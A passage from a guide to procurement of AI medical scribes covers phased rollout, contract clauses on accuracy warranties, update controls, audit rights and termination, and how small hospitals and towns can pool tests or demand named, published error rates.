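A buyer can still introduce a product gradually after it passes. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried AI scribes at about 10 medical centres in late 2025 before it began extending them to every facility, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital could start with a dozen doctors and repeat a small part of the test before adding more.

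Comparative tests clearly find differences between products that a buyer would want to know about, but no published study appears to show that patients come to less harm in hospitals that test scribes this way. A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the result, as when McLeod's evaluators ranked one vendor's notes first and the hospital bought from another.

### Step 5: Put the result in the contract

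The test covers one version of Scribe X, and the vendor can change the product the next day. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses are a good starting point for dealing with such changes, but several need strengthening.

**Warranty.** In the sample clause, the vendor guarantees a minimum accuracy "as measured by [specified methodology]". The hospital should fill in the blank with its definitions from Step 1 and its test from Step 4. The example provides a 5 percent credit for each 0.1 percent shortfall in the system's availability, but no credit for inaccurate notes. A hospital paying $300,000 a year could ask for a quarter's fees, $75,000, whenever the number of severe errors in a retest exceeded the pass mark.

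The council advises hospitals not to let vendors cap damages inappropriately when AI harms patients. Yet its sample clause lifts the cap only for data breaches, intellectual property claims, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. Damages for an ordinary error that injured a patient would still be capped unless the hospital added such errors to the exceptions.

The vendor must describe a planned update at least 30 days ahead and install it in a test system first. The hospital can delay or reject the update, or return to the old version if the new one performs worse. The hospital should also recheck its settings after every update, because the council warns that major updates often reset them to the vendor's defaults. For a scribe, a reset could turn off a requirement for doctors to confirm each note.

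Few hospitals could repeat a 500-note trial after every update. A hospital could instead keep 50 recordings with notes that reviewers have already checked, and run each new version on them. Even if none of the 50 drafts had a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be 6 percent, so this test would reveal only a large decline. The vendor also receives the recordings each time its software processes them, so the hospital should replace some of them regularly to stop the vendor from tuning the product to the test. A full trial once a year would check for more gradual changes.

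**Audit rights.** The sample clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's security, data handling and compliance with the contract on 30 days' notice, and gives the vendor another 30 days to fix any problems the hospital finds. For Scribe X, the hospital should add a right of access to the test behind the advertised figures and to other customers' reports of severe errors, with patients' and hospitals' names removed.

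Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, or after 30 days if the other has broken it and not put that right. The vendor must return the hospital's data within 30 days and provide up to 40 hours of help with the move. The contract should state that a failed retest counts as a breach, because otherwise the vendor could argue that it had supplied the software it promised.

**Publication.** The council's sample confidentiality clause covers "performance benchmarks", so the hospital needs an exception for the results of its own tests.

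Vendors will refuse some of this. The council lists one-sided contracts and vendors' refusal to sign hospitals' patient-data protection agreements as risks for the whole sector, though it gives no figures for how often either happens. Scribe X's vendor could also fairly object to guaranteeing a rate of 1 severe error in 100,000 notes, since no hospital could measure it and the parties would argue about every case. The hospital can then propose a much easier target, such as 1 in 1,000. If the vendor won't guarantee even that, a rate a hundred times worse than the one it advertises, it evidently has little confidence in its own number.

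### What small hospitals and towns can do

A rural clinic with four doctors can't review 500 recordings or rewrite a vendor's contract, so it would gain most from other people's test results. Researchers have already compared scribes in several studies, but they often leave out the products' names, which the clinic needs. Biro and colleagues called their two products A and B, and the interpreter study also withheld its vendors' names, to keep attention on weaknesses that scribes share. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* identifies six scribes in its results only by number. The Veterans Health Administration study compared 11 scribes on visits that included accents, noise and masks, but NEJM Clinician notes that their vendors were undisclosed.

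A result that names the scribe and gives its version number and a date would be far more useful to the clinic than one showing that an unnamed scribe did badly, even though results can go out of date within months. Anonymity may help researchers get access to products or avoid legal disputes. But governments and charities that pay for these studies could require them to name the products, and refuse to fund tests of products whose contracts forbid naming them.

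Large public buyers could do even more by contractually requiring vendors to publish each product's error rates. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs chose Abridge as a supplier of AI scribes to a health system with more than 9 million veterans. If the department set this requirement, small hospitals would benefit from its bargaining power without buying through it.

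Small hospitals could also pool their checks. If 20 of them each checked 60 notes from the same scribe, each would need about 15 hours of listening. Together they would have 1,200 notes, and if they found no severe errors, that would put the severe error rate below 0.25 percent, compared with 5 percent for one hospital alone. They would have to use the same definitions and the same version of the scribe, and an average could hide a problem at one site, such as a noisy clinic or an unusual mix of languages. The group could also negotiate one contract and share the lawyer. Examples of small hospitals buying scribes this way are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much vendors would concede.

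A clinic acting alone can do a short version of the procedure. It can ask for the counts behind the advertised figure and insist on a contract it can leave within 90 days. The American Medical Association (2025) has worked with medical specialty societies on a guide to evaluating AI tools, which may help a practice with no data staff. Two people can also read ten scripts to a scribe in an afternoon. If Scribe X's claim held for visits like the scripted ones, the chance of any severe error in ten drafts would be 1 in 10,000. The vendor might object that the scripts were harder than ordinary visits, but it would then have to explain which visits its figure covers.

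The same approach works for a town that buys AI to write up social workers' home visits. The severe errors would be different, such as leaving out a child's remark about being hit, so social workers should define them and write the scripts. If the town can buy through a state contract, it should ask the state for the test results as well as the price. If the state hasn't tested the product, several towns could ask for a test together, and the state would pay for it only once.
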